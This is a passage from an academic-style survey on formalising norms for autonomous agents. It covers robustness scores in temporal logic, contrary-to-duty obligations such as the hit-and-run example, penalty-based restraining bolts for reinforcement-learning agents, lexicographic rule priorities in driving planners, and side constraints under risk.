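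*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats the size of a negative score as the degree of violation. By that measure, the crew has broken its permission by 5 km/h, and would break it by 10 if it slowed to 40. The score of −5 is correct for a different statement, "at some point the crew exceeds 50", which the crew fell 5 km/h short of satisfying. The same confusion between negating a norm and negating a description was central to the proof that no LTL formula can mean "obligatory".

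Other measures have the same problem. In robust LTL (rLTL), "always slow" has the value 1111 for this crew, so its negation has the value 0000, the lowest grade. If a crew keeps to 50 on 95% of its runs, the probability that it satisfies the negated formula is only 5%. Violation metrics avoid the problem because designers don't negate them. They can give a permission a violation score of zero on every trace, or write it as an exception to another rule.

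Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider (2021), in *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic*, ask separately whether the agent in a trace fulfilled her duties and whether she used her rights. Every trace satisfies a permission when only duties are checked. Suppose a customer collects her goods on day 3 and may return them within 30 days. She uses her right if she returns them on day 31 but not if she returns them on day 37, and neither return violates the permission. For late returns to count as violations, the shop has to add a prohibition on them.

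A permission can also conflict with a prohibition when nobody has done anything. If one norm permits an action on days 3 to 5 and another forbids it on days 4 and 5, nobody can use the permission on those last two days without breaking the prohibition. A trace on which nobody acts contains no violation, so scoring it won't reveal the conflict.

### Chisholm's neighbour

The standard puzzle about duties that follow a violation is the one about helping a neighbour, which Chisholm published in 1963 and McCabe-Dansted and colleagues adapted. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, give it in four sentences:

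1. You ought to help your neighbour.
2. If you help him, you should tell him you are coming.
3. If you don't help him, you shouldn't tell him.
4. You don't help him.

These sentences seem consistent, none of them seems to follow from the others, and together they imply that you shouldn't tell him. But every way of writing them in standard deontic logic makes them contradict each other or makes one of them redundant.

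Suppose we write sentence 2 as "it is obligatory that if you help, you tell" and sentence 3 as "if you don't help, it is obligatory that you don't tell". Sentences 1 and 2 then make telling obligatory, while 3 and 4 make not telling obligatory, which standard deontic logic treats as a contradiction. We could instead write sentence 3 as "it is obligatory that if you don't help, you don't tell". But the duty to help already implies this, because the conditional is true whenever you help.

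*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists sanctions, orderings of models and time-stamped obligations among the many solutions logicians have proposed. Dyadic deontic logic gives each obligation a condition and ranks possible worlds from best to worst. O(tell | help) means that you ought to tell if you help, and it holds when you tell in the best worlds where you help. Standard deontic logic only separates ideal worlds from the rest, whereas this ranking also orders worlds below the ideal. Worlds where you help and tell rank highest. Among worlds where you don't help, those where you don't tell rank above those where you do. The puzzle doesn't determine whether helping without telling is better or worse than doing neither.

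Graded semantics also ranks traces that break a rule. It can supply the ranking that dyadic deontic logic needs only if it ranks traces that break the main duty by what the person does in response.

(Chisholm's example has an awkward order of events, since you tell your neighbour before you fail to help him. Claßen and Delgrande add a simple notion of intention to their logic to handle this. A collision is easier, because the duty to stop comes afterwards.)

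### A hit-and-run with no extra penalty

The rule "never collide, and if you collide, stop" can be written G ¬c ∧ G(c → s). Here c means that the car overlaps some object, and its score is the depth of the overlap in centimetres. The formula s means that the car slows to 1 km/h or less within ten seconds, and its score is 1 minus the car's lowest speed in km/h during that time. Suppose two drivers each hit a parked car to a depth of 3 cm. One stops and stays there, while the other drives off at 40 km/h.

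- At the deepest point of the collision, c scores 3, so ¬c scores −3. "Always" takes the lowest value over the drive, so G ¬c scores −3 for both drivers.
- The conditional c → s means ¬c ∨ s, and "or" takes the larger score. At the deepest point this is the larger of −3 and +1 for the driver who stops, and the larger of −3 and −39 for the driver who leaves.
- The larger of two numbers is never below either of them. At every moment, then, c → s scores at least as high as ¬c, and G(c → s) scores at least as high as G ¬c.
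- "And" takes the smaller score, which is always the score of G ¬c.

| Formula | Stops | Drives off |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬c, "never collide" | −3 | −3 |
| G(c → s), "if you collide, stop" | +1 | −3 |
| Both together | −3 | −3 |

The same would happen with any duty in place of s, because minimum and maximum satisfy the absorption law p ∧ (p ∨ q) = p. That is, min(a, max(a, b)) = a.

The law also holds for truth values. Neufeld and colleagues prove that deleting a contrary-to-duty obligation from a formula for full compliance leaves an equivalent formula, provided no other obligation conflicts with the pair it forms with the primary obligation. For example, if the duties are to avoid collisions and to stop after one, a driver who never collides satisfies both. Equivalent formulas are true of the same traces, so every policy has the same probability of satisfying them. A policy that collides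 on 2% of drives therefore scores 98% whether it always stops afterward or always flees.

This matters when a score is used to guide or judge someone who has already violated a duty, but not when the only question is whether a trace satisfies the whole specification. Lawniczak and Benzmüller find a contrary-to-duty obligation in Article 20 of the EU AI Act, which requires a provider to take corrective action if its high-risk system doesn't conform to the Act. Under a single score for "conform, and if you don't, take corrective action", a provider that recalls a nonconforming system scores no higher than one that leaves it on sale.

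Probabilities can avoid absorption if the calculation starts after the violation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do this in a test in which the wind blows a drone towards a playground. The same method would suit another of their examples, in which someone ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, having failed to, ought to order more medicine next.

### Changing "if" and "and"

The implication in rLTL compares grades of truth, but this doesn't avoid the problem in this formula. At any moment c and s are each simply true or false, and for such statements rLTL's implication agrees with the ordinary one. After one collision, G ¬c has the value 0111. G(c → s) has the value 1111 if the driver stops and 0111 if she flees. "And" takes the lower value, so the whole formula has the value 0111 whether she stops or flees.

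A different formula does separate fleeing from stopping. F c → F(c ∧ s) means "if the car ever collides, then at some point it collides and stops". If the driver flees after her only collision, the premise has the value 1111 and the conclusion 0000, so the implication has the value 0000. Combined with G ¬c, this gives 0000 for fleeing and 0111 for stopping. In LTL and STL this formula would be absorbed as well, because there the negation of F c is G ¬c. But as Tabuada and Neider point out, "always" and "eventually" are not dual in rLTL. A single collision makes F c wholly true but lowers G ¬c by only one grade.

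A single stop satisfies the formula, however, so a driver who collides ten times and stops once gets the same 0111 as one who stops every time. Requiring a stop after each collision means using G(c → s) again, which brings back the absorption. The ranking is also odd, since a driver who commits one hit-and-run gets 0000, while one who collides every Friday forever and stops once gets the higher score of 0011.

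One could instead change how "and" is scored. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022) introduces "exponential robustness", which is sound and rises whenever any part of a conjunction improves. It was designed for teams of robots, where scoring a conjunction by its minimum hides progress on every task but the worst. Under this measure, stopping would improve the driver's score, although adding the duty to stop still doesn't change which traces satisfy the rule.

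How much stopping improves the score depends on the number of clauses. For simplicity, suppose "and" counts positive scores as zero and averages the results, while "or" still takes the larger score. The driver who stops then gets (−3 + 0)/2 = −1.5, and the driver who flees gets −3. If the designer writes the ban on collisions twice, which doesn't change the norm, the driver who stops gets −2. Moreover, the fleeing driver's −3 on the duty to stop is just the depth of the dent counted again, so driving away at 10 km/h gets the same score as driving away at 100.

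### The merchant and the bandits

Neufeld and colleagues saw the effects of absorption in another test with their forest merchant, which earns rewards for gathering wood and ore and for delivering them to a market. Bandits attack in some parts of the forest, and the merchant can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by handing over everything it carries. The researchers used a deterministic version in which escape always fails.

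In this test, the merchant had to be a pacifist, which meant it had to stay out of dangerous areas and negotiate if it was in one. The map made one dangerous area unavoidable. The merchant could avoid a second, but the route through it earned more. A pacifist should therefore negotiate in the first area and go around the second.

The researchers compared three ways of imposing these norms:

| Method | What it required | Result |
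|---|---|---|
| LTL, full compliance | Never be in danger | The merchant could not leave its home area |
| LTL, weak compliance | Whenever in danger, be carrying something and hand it all over | The best route went through both dangerous areas |
| Normative supervisor | Choose a compliant action, or the lesser evil if there is none | The merchant behaved as intended |

The algorithm had produced four clauses for full compliance, such as "never be in danger while carrying wood", but all of them follow from "never be in danger", so the duty to negotiate had disappeared. Weak compliance allows an agent to violate a duty if it then fulfils the duty that follows. Neufeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, deleting the primary obligation from the formula for weak compliance leaves an equivalent formula. This may be acceptable when the law prescribes a remedy for a breach, as with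 the destruction of illegally collected data in the Privacy Act. It is not acceptable in the "gentle murder" puzzle, in which one ought not to kill, but ought to kill gently if one does, because weak compliance would permit any number of gentle murders.

The supervisor avoids both results because it evaluates actions at each step instead of giving the whole journey one verdict. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms allow in the current state, and if none complies, it looks for the least bad one. This takes computing time while the agent is acting, and the agent can't plan ahead to avoid situations in which no action complies.

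The experiment is small. The paper shows one route for each working method on one map, with no scores or repeated trials, and the researchers again chose the LTL routes by hand. This hardly weakens the case against the formulas, since their failure follows from the two proofs, but the only evidence for the supervisor's success is a single route.

### One score for each norm

Defenders of graded scores can reply that nobody has to combine the clauses into one formula. A rulebook could keep one metric for the depth of a collision and another for the lowest speed in the ten seconds after it. The driver who stops gets 3 and 0, and the driver who flees gets 3 and 40. They tie on the collision, so their ranking depends on the rule about stopping.

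This would work for the merchant too. Suppose we count its visits to dangerous areas and the attacks in which it fails to negotiate, and give the first count priority. Negotiating through one area gives 1 and 0, fighting through it gives 1 and 1, and negotiating through both areas gives 2 and 0. Among routes that reach the market, negotiating through one area is best, and it is what a pacifist should do.

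Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, work out such a ranking without any measurements. Their example is a sea patrol with a drone, a helicopter and a boat, under five norms:

1. The drone must monitor a restricted area.
2. If it doesn't, the helicopter must.
3. One of the three must intercept any unauthorised vessel.
4. If none does, one of them must report it.
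5. The drone must not reveal its location.

One situation ranks above another if it complies with some norm that the other violates, and that norm is more severe than every norm that only the first situation violates. Norms 3 and 4 are the most severe, then norm 2, then norms 1 and 5.

If the drone keeps watch and somebody reports the vessel without intercepting it, the patrol breaks only norm 3. If the drone intercepts the vessel while the helicopter keeps watch, the patrol breaks norms 1 and 5. When all violations count equally, the report ranks second and the interception third. When severity is included, the interception stays third and the report falls to sixth. Situations in which nobody intercepts or reports the vessel start at rank 10, and breaking all five norms comes last, at rank 15. The duty to report therefore still affects how patrols rank after they have failed to intercept.

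Gasparini and colleagues also consider the objection that severity is unnecessary because a chain of contrary-to-duty obligations (be in the best class of situations, failing that the second best, and so on) could produce any ranking. They answer that writing the chain would require knowing the ranking in advance. The ordinary robustness score for a speed limit amounts to such a chain: keep to 50, failing that to 51, failing that to 52. It can therefore express a secondary duty to limit the same wrong, such as "if you must speed, stay below 55". But a score for the damage done in a collision can't express the duty to stop afterwards, because stopping is a different act from causing less damage.

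Even a separate score may penalise the wrong thing. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) uses a kind of logic programming in which rules can carry penalties, and the solver reduces the penalties of the most important rules first. Its encoding of contrary-to-duty obligations adds a penalty when an agent neglects the primary duty and the secondary duty does not become obligatory. This penalises a set of conclusions that omits the secondary duty, but a court or controller also needs to penalise an agent who neglects it.

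### Stop, or else

Another reply is to build the connection between the two duties into the logic, as Kharraz and colleagues do with an operator that joins a norm to its reparation. A trace fulfils the pair if it fulfils the main norm, or violates it and then fulfils the reparation by a deadline that runs from the violation. In their example, a customer should accept a home delivery between days 3 and 5. If she misses it, she should collect the parcel from the post station within seven days of the notice. If the notice comes on day 5 and she doesn't collect the parcel until day 18, she violates the pair on day 12.

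Absorption doesn't remove the reparation, because the operator means "or else" rather than "and". But under the operator alone, a customer who was at home and one who went to the post station are equally compliant, which is weak compliance again. Kharraz and colleagues suggest adding an index, 1 for fulfilling the main norm and 2 for fulfilling it only by reparation. For collisions, this gives three grades: no collision, a collision followed by a stop, and a hit-and-run. The grades come from the structure of the norm, so they need no units or weights. They don't reflect how hard the collision was, which would still need a metric.

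*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) records obligations on the trace, beside the facts. It can then define a violation as a state in which something is obligatory and the agent does the opposite, and attach a fine to that violation. In the paper's example, people who test positive must quarantine until they test negative, and anyone who violates this duty must pay a fine by the end of the month. Someone with an explicit permission to leave in an emergency has no such duty while the emergency lasts, so she owes no fine for leaving then. She would owe one if the formula attached the fine to being outdoors.

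In Soldà and colleagues' logic, the duty to quarantine renews at every step until the negative test, even after a violation, so a second day outdoors is a second violation. The logic also allows some conflicts between norms. Suppose a patient ought to report her quarantine before she tests negative, but must not report it while she is breaking it. If she still hasn't reported at the last moment before the test, and is out of quarantine at that moment, she both ought to report and ought not to. This would be a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Soldà and colleagues treat it as one only if the trace leaves open whether she reports, and otherwise record which of the two norms she violated.

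A fragment of this logic, large enough for all the paper's examples, provably translates into LTL without an explosion in length. The translation works because the logic's traces contain statements such as "quarantine is obligatory" as well as "the patient is in quarantine".

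## Can graded scores keep obligations from being traded away?

An obligation is categorical if it binds an agent whatever she would gain by breaking it. A driver may not run over a pedestrian to save a minute, however much somebody pays her for it. (The ambulance crew's exception depends on the emergency, not on the size of the gain.) Scores make categorical obligations hard to preserve, because once a violation and a reward are numbers in the same sum, a large enough reward outweighs the violation.

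### What a load of wood is worth

In their 2024 paper, Neufeld and colleagues give a small example in which a merchant crosses a map with one rock and one tree. The merchant earns 50 points for gathering a load of ore or wood, and another 100 for unloading it at the market. A norm forbids taking wood from the tree, and we can suppose that the merchant loses r points for doing so.

Learning agents normally discount the future, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The merchant reaches the market six steps after the tree, so at the tree the wood is worth 50 + 100γ⁶ to it, or about 103.14 if γ is 0.9. The merchant leaves the tree alone if r is larger than this, and takes the wood and incurs the penalty if r is smaller.

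The merchant obeys the norm only while the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose the designer sets r at 110, and the merchant obeys. If the market price of a load of wood then rises to 120, the wood is worth 50 + 120 × 0.53, or about 114, and the merchant takes it, even though the norm hasn't changed.

A designer could make the penalty for violating a norm far larger than any reward on the map. This would keep the merchant from trading the norm for a reward, but not from trading it for another norm, because any two penalties determine how many violations of one norm are as bad as one violation of the other. If stealing a load of wood and injuring a passer-by each carry a penalty of a million points, the merchant would rather injure one passer-by than steal two loads of wood.

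### Normative restraining bolts

This example uses the normative restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A bolt is a list of temporal-logic formulas, each describing the violation of one norm and carrying a penalty. It resembles Anderson's reduction, with a number in place of V. An automaton tracks each formula, and whenever the formula comes true, its penalty is subtracted from what the agent earns from its ordinary task.

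Earlier restraining bolts rewarded agents for satisfying a formula. This works badly for conditional norms, because a merchant away from trees complies with "take no wood from trees" and collects the reward at every step. In the small example, it could do so by lingering in an area full of bandits instead of going to market. The reward must exceed 103.14 to protect the tree but stay below 59.99 to keep the merchant from lingering, so no reward meets both conditions. Under a penalty for violation, the merchant earns nothing by lingering, and any penalty above 103.14 protects the tree.

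Neufeld and colleagues also tried the method on a larger map, where the merchant had to be a pacifist. The penalty was 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods during an attack. The merchant could not avoid one dangerous area, and it handed over its goods there. It then went around a second one, although the route through it offered more wood and ore. When the researchers had put the duty to hand over the goods in the same LTL formula as the ban on dangerous areas, the duty had disappeared. Here it remained because it had its own penalty.

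A permission is represented as a reward that cancels a penalty. In another test, the merchant loses 100 points for taking wood but gains 100 if it is carrying none at the time, so it takes one load and stops. The total is correct, but a court that looked only at the penalties would record an offence for something the merchant was permitted to do.

The automata also keep information that is lost in the sum. A merchant that takes forbidden wood at a profit still makes the violation formula true, so a designer who counts how often this happens can tell that the merchant broke the norm. The designer can then treat the norm as categorical when judging the merchant, even though the merchant weighs violations against profit.

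### Penalties derived from a ranking

The researchers found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan instead calculate the penalties from the designer's ranking of the norms. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), an agent keeps a separate estimate for each objective. Here each norm is one objective and the agent's ordinary task is another.

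The ranking is a lexicographic order, with the agent's own rewards last. The algorithm finds the policies that would be optimal under some set of penalties and picks one that fits the ranking. A linear program then finds the smallest penalties that make this policy beat all the others. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy fitting the ranking always exists, and that an agent acting optimally under the calculated penalties will follow such a policy.

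In the main test, the merchant's most important norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the next is to stay out of dangerous areas. It can't reach the market without crossing one dangerous area. With only the second norm, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out. With both norms ranked in this order, it crosses that area, avoids the other dangerous one and arrives before sunset.

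The less important norm has the larger calculated penalty, 57.5 for entering a dangerous area compared with 15.5 for missing sunset, so the penalties can't be read as measures of importance. The penalty for danger is probably larger because it has to outweigh all the wood and ore on the route through the second area, whereas the merchant already earns money by going to market and needs little extra incentive to get there.

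On this map, then, no reward outweighs a violation of the top norm. But a lexicographic order should hold for any reward, and these penalties are only just large enough for the rewards on this map. If the price of ore rose, someone would have to recalculate them, and the calculation for two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The designer in the 2024 version had only the penalties. Here the designer also has a ranking, which stays the same when prices change, and the algorithm can use it to derive new penalties.

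Separate estimates also let a designer switch norms on and off without retraining the agent from scratch. In one test, the merchant is forbidden to take wood, but after 15 steps it may do so whenever it carries none. It passes the first tree, takes wood from the second and obeys the ban from then on.

### Two violations later or one now

Neufeld and colleagues also prove that when norms don't conflict, meaning that keeping one never requires breaking another, the best policy minimises the discounted count of violations of each norm. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a violation ten steps from now counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Two such violations count for about 0.70, which is less than one violation now. An agent that minimises the discounted count will therefore choose to break the norm twice later rather than once now.

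Ranking the norms makes this worse. Suppose the agent can't avoid breaking its top norm once, but can delay the violation by one step. The delay lowers the discounted count from 1 to 0.9. Under a strict ranking, that improvement outweighs any number of violations of lower-ranked norms, even if the delay helps no one.

Designers can reduce the effect by choosing a γ closer to 1. At 0.99, a violation ten steps away still counts for about 90% of its undiscounted weight. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) suitably qualifies its claim about an earlier method of Neufeld's, saying that a strictly lexicographic version minimises violations if we disregard the discount factor.

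### The car that stays in the garage

Neufeld and colleagues (2026) argue against strict priority. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions, and it can either take its passenger where she wants to go or stay in the garage. If there is no chance of a collision in the garage and even a tiny one on the road, a lexicographic order keeps the car in the garage, however urgent her journey is.

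The trouble comes from applying a lexicographic order to probabilities. Such an order considers the second norm only when two policies tie on the first, and two policies rarely have exactly the same risk of collision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem for moral theories of all kinds, in which small probabilities of very high stakes can come to dominate every decision.

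Neufeld and colleagues therefore weaken the order. They give each norm i a rank w(i), which several norms can share, and score a policy by the following sum:

ζ = (average reward ÷ highest possible reward) + Σ b^w(i) × (1 − average violations of norm i ÷ most possible violations of norm i)

A norm has b times the weight of a norm one rank below it. If b is 10, norms of rank 1 have a weight of 10 and norms of rank 2 have a weight of 100. A 1983 result by Sherali and Soyster implies that a large enough b reproduces the lexicographic order. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately choose a smaller b, which allows some trading between ranks.

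In the garage, let avoiding collisions have rank 2 and obeying the passenger rank 1. If the car stays put, it scores b² for avoiding collisions and nothing for obedience. If it drives with a collision risk of p, it scores b²(1 − p) + b. Leaving the ordinary reward aside, driving scores higher whenever p is less than 1/b, because one collision counts as much as b disappointed passengers. With b at 10, the car will accept any risk below 10%, which is far too much. To make it refuse risks above one in a million, b has to be a million.

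So the metric lets the car leave the garage by giving collisions a finite penalty. Neufeld and colleagues would probably not object, since they think priorities among norms need some margin for error in real life. But the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, and a value of b that works well in a game may be dangerous on a road.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

They tested the metric on a version of the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. A pellet earns 10 points and clearing the maze earns 500. A ghost that catches Pac-Man ends the game and costs him 500 points, but for a short time after he eats one of two power pellets, he can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers combined four norms in six different ways:

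- Pac-Man may not eat ghosts.
- As an exception, he may eat the blue ghost.
- He has to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100.
- If he eats a ghost, he has to stop for one turn.

The ban and the early meal conflict unless the blue ghost is allowed. The duty to stop is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

To set the penalties, the researchers ran 100 trials for each combination. Each trial picked penalties between 50 and 5,000 points, trained five agents with them, and used ζ with b = 10 to score their play. The agents were trained on the penalties, not on ζ. For the ban alone, the best penalty was 1,637 points per ghost, about eight times the points a ghost is worth.

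The researchers then trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties, for 2.5 to 20 million steps, and had each play 10,000 games. They used two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. For each combination, the table gives the results for the algorithm they had preferred after preliminary tests. Its first row shows what DQN agents did without any norms.

| Norms | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games without an early meal | Games won | Average score |
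|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 (all ghosts) | 65% | 84% | 1,490 |
| No ghosts | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| No ghosts except blue | 0.053 | – | 90% | 1,214 |
| Early meal | – | 5.6% | 83% | 1,441 |
| Early meal, no ghosts | 1.03 | 3.6% | 82% | 909 |
| Early meal, no ghosts except blue | 0.21 | 17% | 89% | 1,223 |
| Early meal, no ghosts, stop after eating | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90% | 1,030 |

With only the ban in force, the agents gave up more than 600 points a game and ate a ghost about once in 110 games. Two earlier methods averaged 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts a game under the same ban. When the ban conflicted with the higher-priority norm of the early meal, the agents ate about one ghost per game, the fewest that norm allowed. They ate more than one in only 5.6% of games, so the ban continued to guide them after they had broken it. They also broke the duty to stop just once in about 300 games.

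The good results in the conflict depended on the algorithm. DQN agents with the same two norms missed the early meal in 41% of games and won only 18%. Agents trained on images of the maze instead of a list of its features learned the simpler combinations but not the conflicts, because the penalty for missing the early meal comes too long after the mistake.

The researchers examined the effect of b by combining the early meal, weighted b², with the ban on all ghosts except blue, weighted b. As b rose, the chosen agents missed slightly fewer early meals but ate many more forbidden ghosts. Their scores also rose, since ghosts earn points. As with the parked car, though less severely, a small gain on the top norm came with a large loss on the one below. The researchers had searched for penalties only at b = 10 and then rescored the same trials for other values, so a new search at a higher b might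 have found better agents.

These agents follow the norms only because the penalties are much larger than the rewards for violating them. A penalty of 1,637 outweighs the 200 points earned by eating a ghost, but the agents would presumably eat ghosts again if each one earned 2,000.

### A strict order between rules and grades within them

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, by Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), keeps the strict order but changes the grades. Each driving rule is an STL formula. A trace that satisfies a rule gets no penalty under it, and a trace that violates the rule gets a penalty equal to the size of its negative robustness score. Their robustness measure combines how far the car breaks a rule with how long it does so.

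They object to strict orders for the same reason as Neufeld and colleagues. Suppose one trace has costs of 3.005 and 100 under two rules, and another has costs of 3.006 and 2. The first trace wins because its cost is 0.001 lower on the higher-priority rule, although it is far worse on the other. They therefore sort the costs into bins. For example, exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h may go in the same bin, while exceeding it by 10 km/h goes in a higher one. Traces in the same bin tie on that rule and are compared on the next.

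In their running example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding collisions ranks highest, then making progress, then staying in lane. Collisions have bins 0 and 1, progress has bins 0 to 6, and lane keeping has bins 0 to 3, where bin 0 means compliance. The planner computes 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane for each plan and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

| Route | Collision | Progress | Lane | Total |
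|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtake without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Overtake further out without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stay in lane and collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Although this is a weighted sum, gains on the two lower rules can't outweigh a collision. Those rules can add at most 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision. The merchant could offset a violation because nothing limited what wood might be worth, but here the bins limit what the car can gain on the lower rules.

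This method works only if costs are sorted into bins or are at least whole numbers. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) notes that a single score can represent a lexicographic order on whole-number costs, but that no function can do so if costs vary continuously. Each possible cost under the first rule would need its own stretch of the number line for ranking costs under the second. Each stretch would contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible. The merchant's penalties are consistent with this result because they only have to lead to the right policy on one map, not rank every possible pair of costs.

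The planner can still trade one rule against another within a bin. If 0.5 and 1 km/h over the limit share a bin, the planner may go the extra half kilometre per hour to satisfy a less important rule. The width of the bin limits how much it can trade. Halder and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random problems with eight rules each, and found that more bins brought the results closer to the strict order. In one example, the planner with five bins above zero for each rule broke the second rule more than it had to, which let it keep the third.

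Bin 0 contains only a cost of exactly zero, so compliance never ties with a violation, however small. This keeps the yes-or-no verdict, but it also keeps some of the sensitivity they complain about. In their main tests, staying in lane ranks above avoiding harsh acceleration, so the car would brake as hard as it could if that were the only way to avoid crossing the lane boundary by a centimetre.

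Those tests used 12 rules, including avoiding collisions, making way for ambulances, keeping to the speed limit and arriving on schedule. Collisions had two bins and the ten rules below them had 32 each, so a collision had a weight of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. At a busy simulated junction, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, braked hard when another driver cut in and then followed that driver. On 1,750 traffic scenarios, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average. Optimising the rules one after another took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly the same. The researchers have not yet tried the planner on a real road.

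The car uses this planner to look for the least bad violation only if an ordinary planner can't find a route that satisfies every rule and an attempt to repair the route also fails. Halder and colleagues add that a safety operator or an automatic check should approve the result, and that without approval the car should carry out an emergency manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The car therefore doesn't evaluate whether a violation would be worthwhile while it has a lawful route. Of the schemes described here, this one comes closest to treating obligations as categorical.

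But the planner doesn't solve the problem of the parked car. It assumes that every other vehicle keeps its current velocity, so it predicts either a collision or no collision for each route. The car can leave the garage because the planner ignores the small chance that the prediction is wrong.

### Side constraints and small risks

Moral philosophers call a rule a side constraint if it limits how people may pursue their goals, instead of being another goal to weigh. If killing the innocent is wrong in this sense, nobody may kill one innocent person to stop two other murders. A planner that minimises the total number of violations would allow that killing.

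Side constraints raise the same difficulty as the car, because a rule against killing doesn't settle how much risk of killing is allowed. Some engineers who use a strict order add a threshold, as philosophers often suggest for such rules. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps every action whose expected cost on the top objective is within a small amount ε of the best, and lets the next objective choose among them. With ε at one in a million, a car could leave the garage whenever the risk of driving was smaller than that, and risks that small would not affect the choice between actions. No gain could justify a risk above the threshold.

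*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a similar method and concedes that the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary". *LPPG-RL* (2025) objects on more practical grounds that some earlier methods needed thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which required prior knowledge and repeated tuning. A designer who uses strict priority to avoid choosing weights may still have to choose thresholds.

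In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that ignoring improbable outcomes creates its own problems. One problem is that the agent's choices come to depend on how we describe the world. If a car has one rule against hitting pedestrians and another against hitting cyclists, each with a slack of one in a million, it may run nearly twice the risk that a single rule against hitting people would allow. The agent also becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. If one route has a risk of one in two million and another one in a billion, both are within the slack, and the car may take the riskier one to save ten seconds.

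Smith and Jackson's example of a skier raises another problem. The skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can stop him only by shooting him. If he means to kill them, shooting him is defence, but he may be innocent and unaware of the danger. Suppose we may shoot if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%, and that there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 3% chance of being innocent. The threshold permits each shooting considered separately but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 5.9%.

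Defenders of side constraints can also reply that many constraints concern what people do intentionally, not everything that happens as a result. A careful driver can be certain that she won't deliberately run anyone over, even though she can't be certain that she won't hit anyone. This helps with the parked car. If its top rule were "never steer at a person", the car could keep that rule as reliably on the road as in the garage. The designer could then rank the rule strictly first and handle the risk of accidents with a threshold or a penalty. The reply doesn't help with the skier, because we would be shooting him intentionally, and our uncertainty is about whether he is innocent.
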